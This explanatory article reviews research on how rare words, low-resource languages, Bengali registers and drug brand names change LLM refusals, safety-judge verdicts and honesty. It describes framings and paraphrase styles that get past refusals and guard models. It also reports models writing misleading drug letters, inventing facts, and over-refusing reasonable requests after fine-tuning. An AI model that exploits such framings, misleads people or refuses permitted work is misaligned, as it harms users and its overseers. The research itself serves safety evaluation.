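Zipf value in all text = Zipf value within the language + log10(language's share of the text)

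The logarithm of 0.000095 is about −4. An everyday Swahili word with a Zipf value of 6 among Swahili texts would therefore have a value of about 2 in the whole collection, as rare as "doorkeeper" in British subtitles. It would still be unsurprising in a Swahili sentence, because the surrounding words make Swahili likely.

Several other things change at the same time, including how well the model understands the request. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* lists capability scores of 97.4% to 99.5% for German and 87.0% to 98.5% for Yoruba. The gap is about one point at the top of these ranges and more than ten at the bottom. A weaker model might fail to refuse a request in Yoruba because it didn't understand the request.

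Translation quality varies too. In the extended conversations, Marx and Dunaiski found that harmful answers were more common in languages with better machine translations, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. These correlations seem to rest on only a handful of languages. A plausible explanation is that the model can't give a useful harmful answer when the translation garbles the request. Poor translation can therefore make refusals in a language look stronger than they are, as well as weaker.

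The appropriate response to a prompt may change even when the translation is accurate. Vij and colleagues describe a prompt meant to test whether models would help violate the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotators judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, under which the copyright expired in 2016, so the models had no reason to refuse. Models also tended to avoid a direct "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it would be impolite, so a count of explicit refusals could be too low.

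How a model splits text into tokens is another possible cause. *IndicSafe* found that two multilingual tokenizers could represent every character in its prompts, which is evidence against unrepresentable characters as the cause. But these weren't the tokenizers of the models that had refused the prompts, and splitting words into more pieces could still have an effect.

### A harm signal below the threshold

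The remaining difference is safety training, which mostly uses English. It could leave a model unable to recognize harm in other languages, or able to recognize it but less likely to refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that make up more than 1% of the text, 78.9% in those that make up 0.1–1%, and 43.9% in those that make up less than 0.1%. The old gap therefore persisted in these small models from 2024. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

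For each request x, the researchers took the model's hidden state h(x) at the last token and measured how far it lay along a direction v:

harm score = h(x) · v

The direction v runs from the average state for harmless requests to the average state for harmful ones, and both averages use only the ten high-resource languages. In the low-resource languages, harmful requests still usually scored higher along v than harmless ones. For most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely refused.

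But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when the score exceeds 5. In English, harmful requests score 8 and harmless ones 2. In Khmer, they score 4 and −1. The score still separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly in Khmer, but the model answers both because neither scores above 5. Adding some of v to the hidden state restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it. Some harmful requests still got answers, so low scores don't fully explain the missing refusals.

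Like the probe for grammatical mood, this direction may partly track vocabulary rather than harm. The choice of languages also matters. Aziz and colleagues extended an earlier test set, PolyRefuse, and *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original. The extended set has six low-resource languages by the Common Crawl measure, but languages also differ in other resources, such as available software and datasets.

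Aziz and colleagues used their finding to build a repair that needs no retraining. A small classifier reads the hidden state, then strengthens the harm direction for requests it classifies as harmful and removes it for the others. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 54.5 points above the rate for harmless ones, compared with about 34 points without the repair. For two of the three models, the classifier increased this difference even without examples from the low-resource language.

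If rare English words also lowered the harm score a little, refusals would fall mainly for requests already close to the threshold. Nobody seems to have measured this. The languages in this experiment differ from English far more than "vespiary" differs from "wasp nest", so the size of the shift is weak evidence of how a synonym would affect the score.

### Five versions of the same harms

Varying the wording within one language removes some of these problems. Registers are varieties of a language used in different settings, and Bengali's formal and colloquial registers differ greatly. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, August 2026) introduced BanglaSafe, a test of 879 prompts about harms in Bangladesh. A native speaker wrote 309 of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570, and native speakers checked each one.

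Each prompt belongs to one of five conditions. The two English conditions are a direct question and a request from someone who claims to be a researcher. The three Bengali conditions are a formal news report, a colloquial plea for help that mixes in many English words, and an official's request in the style of a case file. Islam and colleagues collected one response to each prompt from 18 models, for a total of 15,822. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each response as a refusal, legal or policy information, partly harmful, or fully harmful. A partly harmful response names tactics or channels but leaves out the details someone would need to use them.

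| Condition | Prompts | Partly or fully harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, direct question | 173 | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, researcher | 165 | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Bengali, formal news report | 174 | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali, colloquial plea | 190 | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Bengali, official request | 177 | 55.7% | 14.0% |

Models gave unsafe answers 17 percentage points more often to requests in formal news Bengali than to matched requests in colloquial Bengali, and 13 points more often than to matched requests in direct English. The gap between the two Bengali registers appeared in 17 of the 18 models. A second judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 50.0% of all responses unsafe, close to Claude's 53.6%. The overall unsafe rate was lower for the human-written prompts (47.6%) than for the generated ones (56.9%), and Islam and colleagues don't report the register gap separately for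 each set.

The 13-point increase from English appears only if partly harmful answers count as unsafe. Those rose from 31.7% to 49.9%, while fully harmful answers fell from 18.7% to 13.5%. Both English conditions had a higher share of fully harmful answers than any of the three Bengali ones. Models may give fewer usable details when they write in Bengali. The boundary between the two labels is also uncertain. When two native speakers labelled 300 responses, their agreement on the four labels was only 0.286, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.586 when they only had to separate safe from unsafe.

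The increase also varied widely across models. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 14.5% unsafe answers in direct English to 87.9% in formal Bengali, and Gemma-4-26B went from 18.5% to 90.8%. Without these two Google models, the average increase falls from 13 points to 5.4. Six models gave fewer unsafe answers in formal Bengali than in English.

The 13-point difference reflects a change in framing as well as language, because a direct question became a news report. Moving from direct English to colloquial Bengali lowered the overall rate by nearly 5 points. The fairest comparison of languages is between the English researcher and the Bengali official, who both claim institutional authority. On matched requests, the rate of unsafe answers was 4.4 points higher in Bengali, but the official also names an organisation and cites laws, so the two differ in more than language.

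### Missing words in the safety data

Islam and colleagues looked for a cause in twelve public English safety datasets with 80,587 prompts. They searched for 20 terms tied to harms in Bangladesh, such as the local names for a drug and for an informal way of moving money. The only match was a single use of "dowry" that had no connection to Bangladesh. By contrast, "methamphetamine" appeared 290 times and "money laundering" 177 times. The datasets mentioned Bangladesh twice and India 85 times.

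This is a gap in coverage, but its effect on the models is uncertain. Several of the datasets, including XSTest and SORRY-Bench, are tests, not training data. Commercial developers also have private safety data, which may include Bengali. A model can also learn from pretraining that a local drug name refers to methamphetamine, then apply what it learned about refusing questions on that drug.

Missing terms also can't explain why formal and colloquial Bengali got different results, because both use the same local terms. Islam and colleagues make this point and conclude that the failure is "interpretive rather than lexical". They think models treat the formal prompt as a journalism assignment and put harmful information into the article.

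### A news report and a plea for help

The evidence for that reading is weaker than the evidence for the 17-point gap itself. One of the researchers read 200 unsafe responses to formal prompts and found that 194 were written as newspaper articles, with features such as invented bylines and section headings. But the prompts were framed as news reports, so any model that complied would be expected to write an article. The sample also included only unsafe responses, from the five models and five kinds of harm where these were most common, so it does not show that the news framing caused them. Comparing them with safe responses to the same prompts would be more informative.

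The framing is still a plausible cause, because the two versions make slightly different requests. The colloquial prompts are written as someone asking a friend for help or describing a personal emergency, while the formal ones suggest a reporter investigating a crime. In one published example about human trafficking, Grok 4.3 answered the formal version, citing the user's stated aim of raising awareness, but refused the colloquial version, which stated no such aim. A person might reasonably draw the same distinction, although a stated purpose is easy to invent.

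BanglaSafe contains formal news reports and colloquial pleas, but no colloquial news reports or formal pleas. The 17-point difference therefore combines the effects of wording and framing. Testing formal pleas would help separate them, because formal pleas would draw as many unsafe answers as the news reports if wording alone were responsible, and as few as the colloquial pleas if framing alone were.

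The official requests, which are in formal Bengali but aren't framed as news, drew unsafe answers 6.8 points less often than the news reports on matched requests. Framing therefore seems to matter even when the language stays formal. The official requests still drew unsafe answers about 10 points more often than the colloquial ones, which could be due to the formal wording or the claim to authority.

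So the results support the "interpretive" half of the conclusion better than the "rather than lexical" half. The researchers didn't change the words while keeping the framing fixed, so they can't rule out an effect of vocabulary. They also included no harmless prompts, and models may refuse more requests of every kind in colloquial Bengali, as Opus 4.6 seems to do slightly in Arabic and Hindi, or may understand it less well. If developers responded by making models refuse crime questions in news style, they would hurt real Bangladeshi reporters.

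### Which register is rarer

Young Bangladeshis text and chat in colloquial Bengali mixed with English, so for them it is the common register. In a model's pretraining data, Bengali news prose may be more common, because newspapers publish their articles on the web and most private messages never reach it. Both registers are almost certainly rare in public English safety data. Among the everyday requests used in post-training, chat-like Bengali may be more common than news prose. Islam and colleagues didn't count either register in any of these sources.

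Models gave more unsafe answers to prompts in formal news Bengali than to colloquial ones. If the formal register is more common in pretraining, this would contradict a simple rule that rare wording weakens refusals. It would fit mismatched generalization if safety training hardly covers news prose. The colloquial prompts might be closer to the safety data because they are written like ordinary requests to an assistant.

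Mixing in English doesn't protect against unsafe answers in general, though the English words in the colloquial prompts might also connect them to English safety training. The median share of Latin letters was 2.9% in the news reports, 7.9% in the colloquial prompts and 18.1% in the official requests, yet the official requests drew more unsafe answers than the colloquial prompts. Among the official requests, those with more Latin letters drew unsafe answers more often.

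The existing responses could support a better test of word frequency. All 174 formal prompts have the same news framing, so comparing them with one another would avoid comparing a reporter's question with a plea for help. One could calculate each prompt's average Zipf value in Bengali and check whether prompts with rarer words were refused less often. The analysis would have to account for the different crimes in the prompts, and 174 is a small sample for this purpose.

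## Safety judges faced with rare words

In large refusal experiments, researchers usually have another model, a safety judge, label each answer as a refusal or as compliance, or each request as safe or unsafe, and few read every answer themselves. If rare words cause the judge to mislabel items, researchers can mistake a change in the judge's accuracy for a change in the assistant's behaviour.

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) studied when a judge uses extra information about a request. They compared judges' verdicts with measured word frequencies, which few safety studies have done.

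### Explaining new slang to a judge

The 13 judges tested were ten general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three models with extra training in safety classification, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4. Each judge read a user's request and a safety policy, then answered "safe" or "unsafe".

The first set contains 194 English requests that mention slang or events from after July 2024, which is close to when many judges' training data ends. Human annotators labelled 61 of them unsafe and 133 safe, and wrote a short explanation of each new term. For example, "Learn Chinese" is a taunt for athletes who play badly. It implies that they will end up on a team in China. The second set contains 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which require local knowledge. The judges saw each request with no explanation, with the right explanation and with an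 explanation written for a different request.

The researchers scored the judges with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe requests that the judge flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a judge flags 60 of the English requests as unsafe, and 40 of those really are unsafe. Its precision is 67%, its recall is 66% and its F1 is 0.66. If it caught four more unsafe requests and raised four fewer false alarms, its F1 would rise to 0.73. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a judge that labeled every request safe would be right 69% of the time.

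Explanations for the request being judged raised F1 on the English set by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. The gain was 0.09 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with explanations. Explanations for a different request had little effect, so the gain came from their content, not the longer prompt. On the multilingual set, explanations brought no consistent gain, probably because most judges could already interpret the regional terms.

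### Rarer words and less settled verdicts

Alloula and colleagues then looked at which verdicts changed when they added an explanation. They measured word frequency in 10 billion tokens of web text per language from the public collection FineWeb. They ignored the 200 most common words and gave each request the Zipf value of its rarest remaining word. The question about the "vespiary" would get a very low value, even if its other words were common.

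In both sets, judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rarer words. They also changed their verdicts about twice as often on the English set as on the multilingual set. A quarter of the words in the English set were missing from the frequency list, compared with about 3% in the multilingual set.

Measuring a request's rarity by its rarest word is sensible when one obscure term decides whether the request is safe. But longer requests have more chances to contain a rare word, so the measure partly reflects length. Requests with rare words may also be closer to the border between safe and unsafe, so any added text could change the verdict. Comparing the effects of right and wrong explanations at each level of frequency would help separate this sensitivity to added text from the judges' lack of knowledge.

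Many words in the English set are also new, which is different from being rare. "Vespiary" is an old word that probably appears many times in large models' training data, while slang from last year may not appear in a judge's training data at all. A common word can also acquire a meaning that the judge wasn't trained on. Alloula and colleagues found that explaining such words changed many verdicts in some cases and none in others. No judge changed its verdict on a request about "Learn Chinese", which also makes sense when read literally. Verdicts changed 38% of the time on a request that used "LeBron" as a sexual euphemism, perhaps because the sentence made little sense as a remark about the basketball player.

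Alloula and colleagues added information to each request without changing its original words, so their results concern sensitivity to context, not wording. A good judge should change its verdict if the added information reveals that a harmless-looking request is harmful. But if a judge changes its verdict because "wasp nest" became "vespiary", at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. The study doesn't measure how often rewording alone changes a verdict.

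### Giving familiar words new meanings

In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) varied word frequency more systematically. They told nine models that a Mandarin noun had a new meaning, for example that the word for "programmer" means "apple", and then had them translate a sentence containing the noun into English. They used 150 nouns for animals, fruits, vehicles, occupations and musical instruments, and divided each category into high, medium and low frequency.

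In the first experiment, the new meaning came from a different category, so one of the two meanings usually made the sentence absurd. In the second, it came from the same category, so both meanings fitted. The models used the new meaning more often for rarer words in both:

| Frequency of the Mandarin noun | New meaning from another category | New meaning from the same category |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70.9% | 76.1% |
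| Medium | 75.3% | 79.5% |
| Low | 79.0% | 83.1% |

To check whether the models didn't know the rarer nouns, Wu and colleagues kept only the cases where a model had given the usual translation when no new meaning was supplied. The odds of using the new meaning were still about twice as high for low-frequency nouns as for high-frequency ones.

The frequency groups are relative to each category, so the high and low groups overlap when categories are combined. For example, "electrician", in the low group for occupations, is more common in the researchers' word counts than "bass drum", in the high group for instruments. Comparing nouns across the whole range of frequencies might show a larger effect.

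Other features of the prompt mattered more than frequency. In the first experiment, models used the new meaning 64% of the time when the sentence suited the old meaning and 86% of the time when it suited the new one. Letting a model reason before it answered could also limit the effect of frequency. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 never used the new meaning when the prompt said to ignore it, and used it more than 99% of the time under the other four prompts.

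### Weaker expectations about rare words

The judge study and the translation study fit the same explanation. When a word appears often in a model's training data, its learned meaning is strong, and a sentence or two of new information may not override it. The learned meaning of a rare word is weaker, so the same information has more influence.

Bayes' rule gives a simple version of this:

odds of the new meaning = odds before the explanation × strength of the explanation

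In an invented example, an explanation multiplies the odds of a word's new meaning by 20. For a common word, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the explanation raises the new meaning's probability to about 17%. For a rare word, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the probability rises to about 83%. This calculation fits the pattern, but neither experiment shows that models make it.

The idea comes from Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. If a model is told that Harry hugged Voldemort and then asked how friendly they are, it can draw on its training text about the two enemies, but if it is told that Susie hugged Alia, it has to rely mostly on the prompt. Du and colleagues measured how much adding statements to a prompt changed a model's answers about different people, places and things. In a Pythia model, whose training text is public, the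 answers changed less for names that appeared more often in that text.

Judges may also default strongly to the usual meaning of "safe", even when a policy redefines it. Alloula and colleagues gave judges altered safety policies that should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on the multilingual set, but only about 5% changed. When the researchers kept the same rules but renamed the two labels "1" and "2", judges followed the altered policies more than twice as well. This result concerns the labels, not the words in the request, but it fits the idea that familiar terms are harder to redefine.

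The explanation predicts that the rest of the prompt will matter more when the key term is rare. A reassuring sentence should lower refusals further than it would with a common term, and an alarming one should raise them further. The explanation doesn't predict that rare wording will make an assistant refuse more or less often overall. An experiment that presents each request by itself would miss the effect of the surrounding text.

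### Judges and changes of style

Other experiments changed the wording that judges read, though none varied frequency alone. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased assistants' answers and scored each version with six guard models, which screen text for harm. One model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", 0.41 and labelled it unsafe.

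Under 1% of the answers that a model confidently labelled safe had at least one ordinary paraphrase that it labelled unsafe. With paraphrases in the style of Shakespeare, legal documents, melodrama or pirates, the figure was 6–49%, depending on the model. These styles use rarer words, but they also change the grammar and tone, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos used a small model to reject bad paraphrases, but on a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning, according to human ratings.

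Training the guard models to score paraphrases of the same answer alike reduced changes of verdict overall. But for confidently safe answers in the unusual styles, changes became less common in three models and more common in the other three.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, checked more carefully whether rewriting changed the meaning. They had a model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news or stories, then collected new human labels, which almost perfectly matched the original ones. A judge from the HarmBench safety test missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% as stories. The miss rate of WildGuard, the judge in the experiments on grammatical mood, rose from 2% to 12%, while Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on stories than on the originals. With only 50 harmful answers, 2% is a single answer, so the smaller changes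 are uncertain.

The wording of a judge's instructions can also matter. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that four judges reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites of a safety policy as to real changes in it. Alloula and colleagues reworded the judges' instructions in their own study and found that most judges' accuracy stayed about the same. The two findings are compatible, because accuracy can stay the same when some verdicts become right and others become wrong.

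### A difference that does not exist

Suppose an assistant complies with 40% of requests in common wording and 40% in rare wording. A judge detects 95% of the compliant answers to common wording but only 80% of those to rare wording, perhaps because the assistant repeats the rare words in its answers. The judge never mistakes a refusal for compliance. The experiment then measures:

common wording: 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%

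rare wording: 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%

The researchers would conclude that rare wording lowers compliance by 6 points, although it has no effect. With 1,000 independent answers to each wording, the difference would be statistically significant, and more answers would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The same judge could hide a real effect. If rare wording raised true compliance to 47.5%, measured compliance would be 38% for both wordings.

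Judges can also mistake refusals for compliance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula, here applied to compliance:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of compliant answers that the judge labels as compliant, and specificity is the share of refusals that it labels as refusals. If the judge in the example also mislabelled 10% of refusals of rare wording, the measured rate for rare wording would rise from 32% to 38%, and the errors would happen to cancel. For a safer assistant that complied with 5% of requests in either wording, the errors would not cancel, and the measured rates would be 4.75% for common wording and 13.5% for rare wording.

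Errors of this size are realistic. The HarmBench judge missed far more harmful answers in story form, but wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones (14% instead of 22%). If 40% of answers were truly harmful in both forms, a judge with these error rates would flag 48% of the original answers and 34% of the stories.

Two safety judges can agree closely overall and still make the same mistakes with rare words. Zhang and colleagues report agreement of at least 0.96 both when their judge labelled the same answers again and when they compared it with another judge, but this doesn't rule out shared mistakes. The two judges of the Bengali answers found similar overall rates of unsafe answers, which doesn't show that they were equally accurate in each register. Answers that read strangely are a particular risk, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges can do little better than chance on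 the distorted text that some attacks produce.

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct for it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a standard formula that reverses the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, specificity is 1, so the correction divides each measured rate by the judge's sensitivity. Dividing 38% by 0.95 and 32% by 0.80 gives 40% both times. But a researcher who checked the judge only on common wording would divide both rates by 0.95 and get 40% and 33.7%, which makes the false difference slightly larger.

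Fiedler found a much worse case when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that false gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. A judge's error rates could also differ between common and rare wordings, so a refusal study needs separate human checks of the judge for each.

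## Honest answers under familiar and unfamiliar names

An assistant can also go wrong on a harmless question by giving false information. Honesty here covers two behaviours. An assistant answers truthfully if it asserts nothing that contradicts what it can recall when asked directly, and it admits ignorance if it says it doesn't know when it can't recall the answer. Honesty differs from accuracy, the share of questions the assistant gets right, because lucky guesses raise accuracy and saying "I don't know" lowers it, even when that is the best available answer.

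Comparing two names tests invariance only if both refer to the same thing. "Where was Mark Twain born?" and "Where was Samuel Clemens born?" have the same answer, because Twain was Clemens's pen name. Replacing Twain with an obscure novelist changes the question, and "I don't know" may then be the right reply.

Drugs supply hundreds of usable pairs. Each has a generic name, such as ibuprofen, and usually at least one brand name, such as Advil.

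### Brand names in medical exams

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, introduced RABBITS, a test based on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They replaced generic drug names with brand names and changed nothing else. A physician chose one brand name for each of 525 generic drugs. Two physicians then removed questions that the swap had spoiled, for example by putting the brand name of a skin cream into a question about a drug given intravenously. This left 726 questions with an average of about two swapped names each.

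Of 23 models, 21 did worse with the brand names, and accuracy fell by about 4 points on average.

| Model | Original questions | With brand names | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 89.4% | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | −2.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% | −4.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6% | 69.7% | −6.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 76.6% | 72.8% | −3.8 |
| Command R+ | 60.9% | 52.9% | −8.0 |
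| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% | +4.1 |

GPT-4o got 21 fewer questions right and Llama-3-70B got 49 fewer. The commercial models' scores call for some caution because the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 97% on the original questions, well above GPT-4o. Either the scoring went wrong or the model's training data included the answers.

Gallifant and colleagues stress that the larger models can match brand names to generic ones with over 97% accuracy, but failing to match the rest could still lower their scores. With two swapped names per question, about 6% of questions (1 − 0.97²) would contain at least one name that a model can't match if it fails on 3% of names. If it guessed among four options on those questions, GPT-4o would lose about 3.9 points, more than it actually lost. The same calculation gives about 3 points for Llama-3-70B, less than half of its actual loss. Small gaps in knowledge could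 therefore explain GPT-4o's result, while Llama seems to have had trouble using names that it could match.

### What a brand name changes

Brand names are much rarer than generic names in training text. In Dolma, a public collection of training text, the median generic name occurs 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times, a difference of about 2.3 points on the Zipf scale. The brand-name median covers thousands of names, many of them obscure, so the gap is probably smaller for the 525 pairs in the test, where a physician picked the brand.

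A generic name also contains a clue that a brand name usually lacks. The World Health Organization standardizes the endings of generic names to indicate the type of drug, so "-cillin" marks a relative of penicillin. Someone who has never heard of aripiprazole can still learn something from its ending, but not from "Abilify". Some of the lost accuracy may come from losing the ending, regardless of how common the brand name is.

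The name may also suggest who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined how models name psychiatric drugs. Among answers that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, 35.3% of those written for patients used its brand name, Zoloft, compared with 16.5% of those written for clinicians. If models make the same association when they read a question, a brand name could prompt an answer suited to a patient. This would matter more in conversation than in a multiple-choice exam.

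Gallifant and colleagues favour another explanation, that models have memorized exam questions and do worse when the text changes. They searched Dolma for runs of eight words from the exams and found matches for 99% of MedQA's test questions and 34% of MedMCQA's. Yet accuracy fell less on MedQA. They suggest it held up better there because the models had seen so much of the test in training, and they cite OLMo-1.7-7B, a model trained only on Dolma, which lost 3 points on MedMCQA and none on MedQA. This is weak evidence, because OLMo got only 31% of MedQA right when guessing would give 25%, so its score there had little room to fall.

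Two versions of Llama-3-8B with extra medical training are better evidence for memorization. They scored 80% and 85% on the original questions, compared with 60% for the ordinary model. When the names changed, they lost 14 and 15 points, twice the ordinary model's loss. Much of their apparent gain in medical knowledge depended on the exact wording of the exam.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer ones. Later tests of other medical vocabulary found smaller effects. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), swapping professional and everyday terms lowered the accuracy of small open models by 1.8 points on average and left GPT-4.1 Nano's unchanged. Adding false content to the prompt lowered accuracy by 6.8 and 8.0 points. One model's accuracy had a margin of error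 of about 5 points either way, so a loss as small as GPT-4o's on RABBITS could easily go unnoticed.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) also reports that simple synonym swaps, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", often made little difference. But automatic swaps can change the question. Another of the paper's examples replaces "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it.

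An exam that forces a model to choose one of four answers can't measure whether it would admit ignorance. A model that doesn't recognize a brand name has to guess, even if it would have told a patient that it didn't know the name.

### Letters about two names for one drug

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested truthfulness more directly. They asked five models for a persuasive letter warning people about new side effects of a brand-name drug and telling them to take its generic counterpart instead. Since the two are the same drug, the letter would mislead its readers. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote it for all 50 drugs, and Llama-3-8B wrote it for 47. Llama-3-70B refused most often, for 21 of the 50. The results were similar when the researchers swapped the two names.

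The premise could conceivably be true, because brand and generic versions share an active ingredient but can differ in their other ingredients, and a manufacturing fault can affect only one of them. A model could also treat the letter as a writing exercise. But the models' behaviour changed sharply when the prompt included permission to refuse and an instruction to recall how the two names were related. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then refused and gave the right reason in 47 of 50 cases. They evidently had the relevant knowledge but had not used it to check the first request.

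Much of the improvement came from permission to refuse. With that permission alone, GPT-4o refused 31 requests and GPT-4 refused 32. Smaller models benefited less reliably. With both hints, Llama-3-8B refused 33 requests without identifying what was wrong with them.

Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B on 300 examples of good refusals. Before training, GPT-4o-mini refused 12 of 100 false requests about cancer drugs, which were not in the training set. After training, it refused all 100 and gave the right reason in 79. The training also carried over to false requests about singers, writers and places with two names. However, the trained GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, such as letters about real drug recalls, and the trained Llama-3-8B with only 12. This looks like the over-refusal that safety training often causes, though the researchers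 consider it a successful balance.

Chen and colleagues ranked generic drug names by how often they occur in large collections of training text, then took ten drugs from each of five levels, from the most common down to those ranked around 400th. In the basic test, the three GPT models complied every time at every level. Because compliance could not rise any further, the test could not show any effect of frequency.

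The 31 and 32 refusals after permission alone would be more informative. If most were for common drugs, that would suggest models notice a false premise more easily under familiar names. The researchers have published the responses, so anyone can check, but ten drugs per level could reveal only a large difference. The drugs also differ in more than frequency, a weakness that comparing two names for the same drug would avoid.

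Models also often fail to correct false premises that don't involve drug names. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), no leading model corrected more than 30% of the false assumptions in cancer patients' questions.

### How a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

Whether a model answers a question or declines depends partly on whether the name in it is familiar. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and leads the model to say that it doesn't have enough information. When the question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress this circuit and the model answers. The circuit stays on for "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model consistently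 replied that Batkin plays chess.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in open models from Google and Meta. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. As in the experiments on grammatical mood, they used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden state into features, then scored each feature:

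separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Some features scored highly for all four kinds of name, and others did the reverse. Strengthening a feature for unknown names made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model greatly reduced refusals about unknown names, and the model invented answers instead. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added signal was about twice as large as the hidden state, so the experiment shows that the feature can cause refusals, but it is weaker evidence of how much the feature matters in ordinary use.

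The researchers found these features in a model that had only been pretrained, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have connected "I don't know" to the model's existing ability to recognize names.

Recognizing a name is different from knowing the answer, and the two can come apart:

| | The model can recall the fact | The model can't recall the fact |
|---|---|---|
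| The name seems familiar | Correct answer | Invented answer |
| The name seems unfamiliar | Needless "I don't know" | Honest "I don't know" |

A model is most likely to make up an answer when a name is only half familiar. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes recognizes a person's name but has no other information about them. Recognizing the name can still switch off Claude's default refusal, and it then makes up something plausible. For example, when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized his name and gave a famous paper that other people wrote. When asked about a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

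A rare name for a familiar thing could therefore cause two opposite errors. If the model doesn't recognize "Samuel Clemens", it may decline to say where Clemens was born, although it can answer for Mark Twain. If it partly recognizes the name, it may invent a birthplace. Ferrando and colleagues reported a similar case, in which the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the feature for unknown names. But a misspelling could refer to someone else, and they didn't compare the model's answers under the two spellings.

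### Invented drugs with real endings

A made-up drug name can seem partly familiar if it has a real drug ending. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) added real endings to invented stems, producing names such as "dimicillin". As a control, they also made names with invented endings, such as "dimiglimto". They asked ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, what each drug was and whether it worked for a given condition.

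The real endings made models more likely to treat an invented drug as genuine. In the multiple-choice test, larger models were more prone to this than smaller ones, even though one option was that the drug didn't exist. Some models described "tablecillin" as a medicine. Most answers that accepted a nonexistent drug expressed no uncertainty. The researchers read 70 of them, and nearly 79% contained information about real drugs. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more cautious, but also slightly less likely to recognize real drugs.

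To find out how much models rely on endings for real drugs, Mo and colleagues replaced the stem, the ending or both with nonsense. They then compared the probability that a model gave to the right definition, or to the drug being real:

ending score = (probability with only the real ending − probability with neither part) ÷ (probability with the full name − probability with neither part)

As an invented example, suppose the probability is 0.9 for the full name, 0.7 when only the ending is real and 0.1 when neither part is. The ending score is then (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75, so the ending accounts for three quarters of the increase in probability from the full name.

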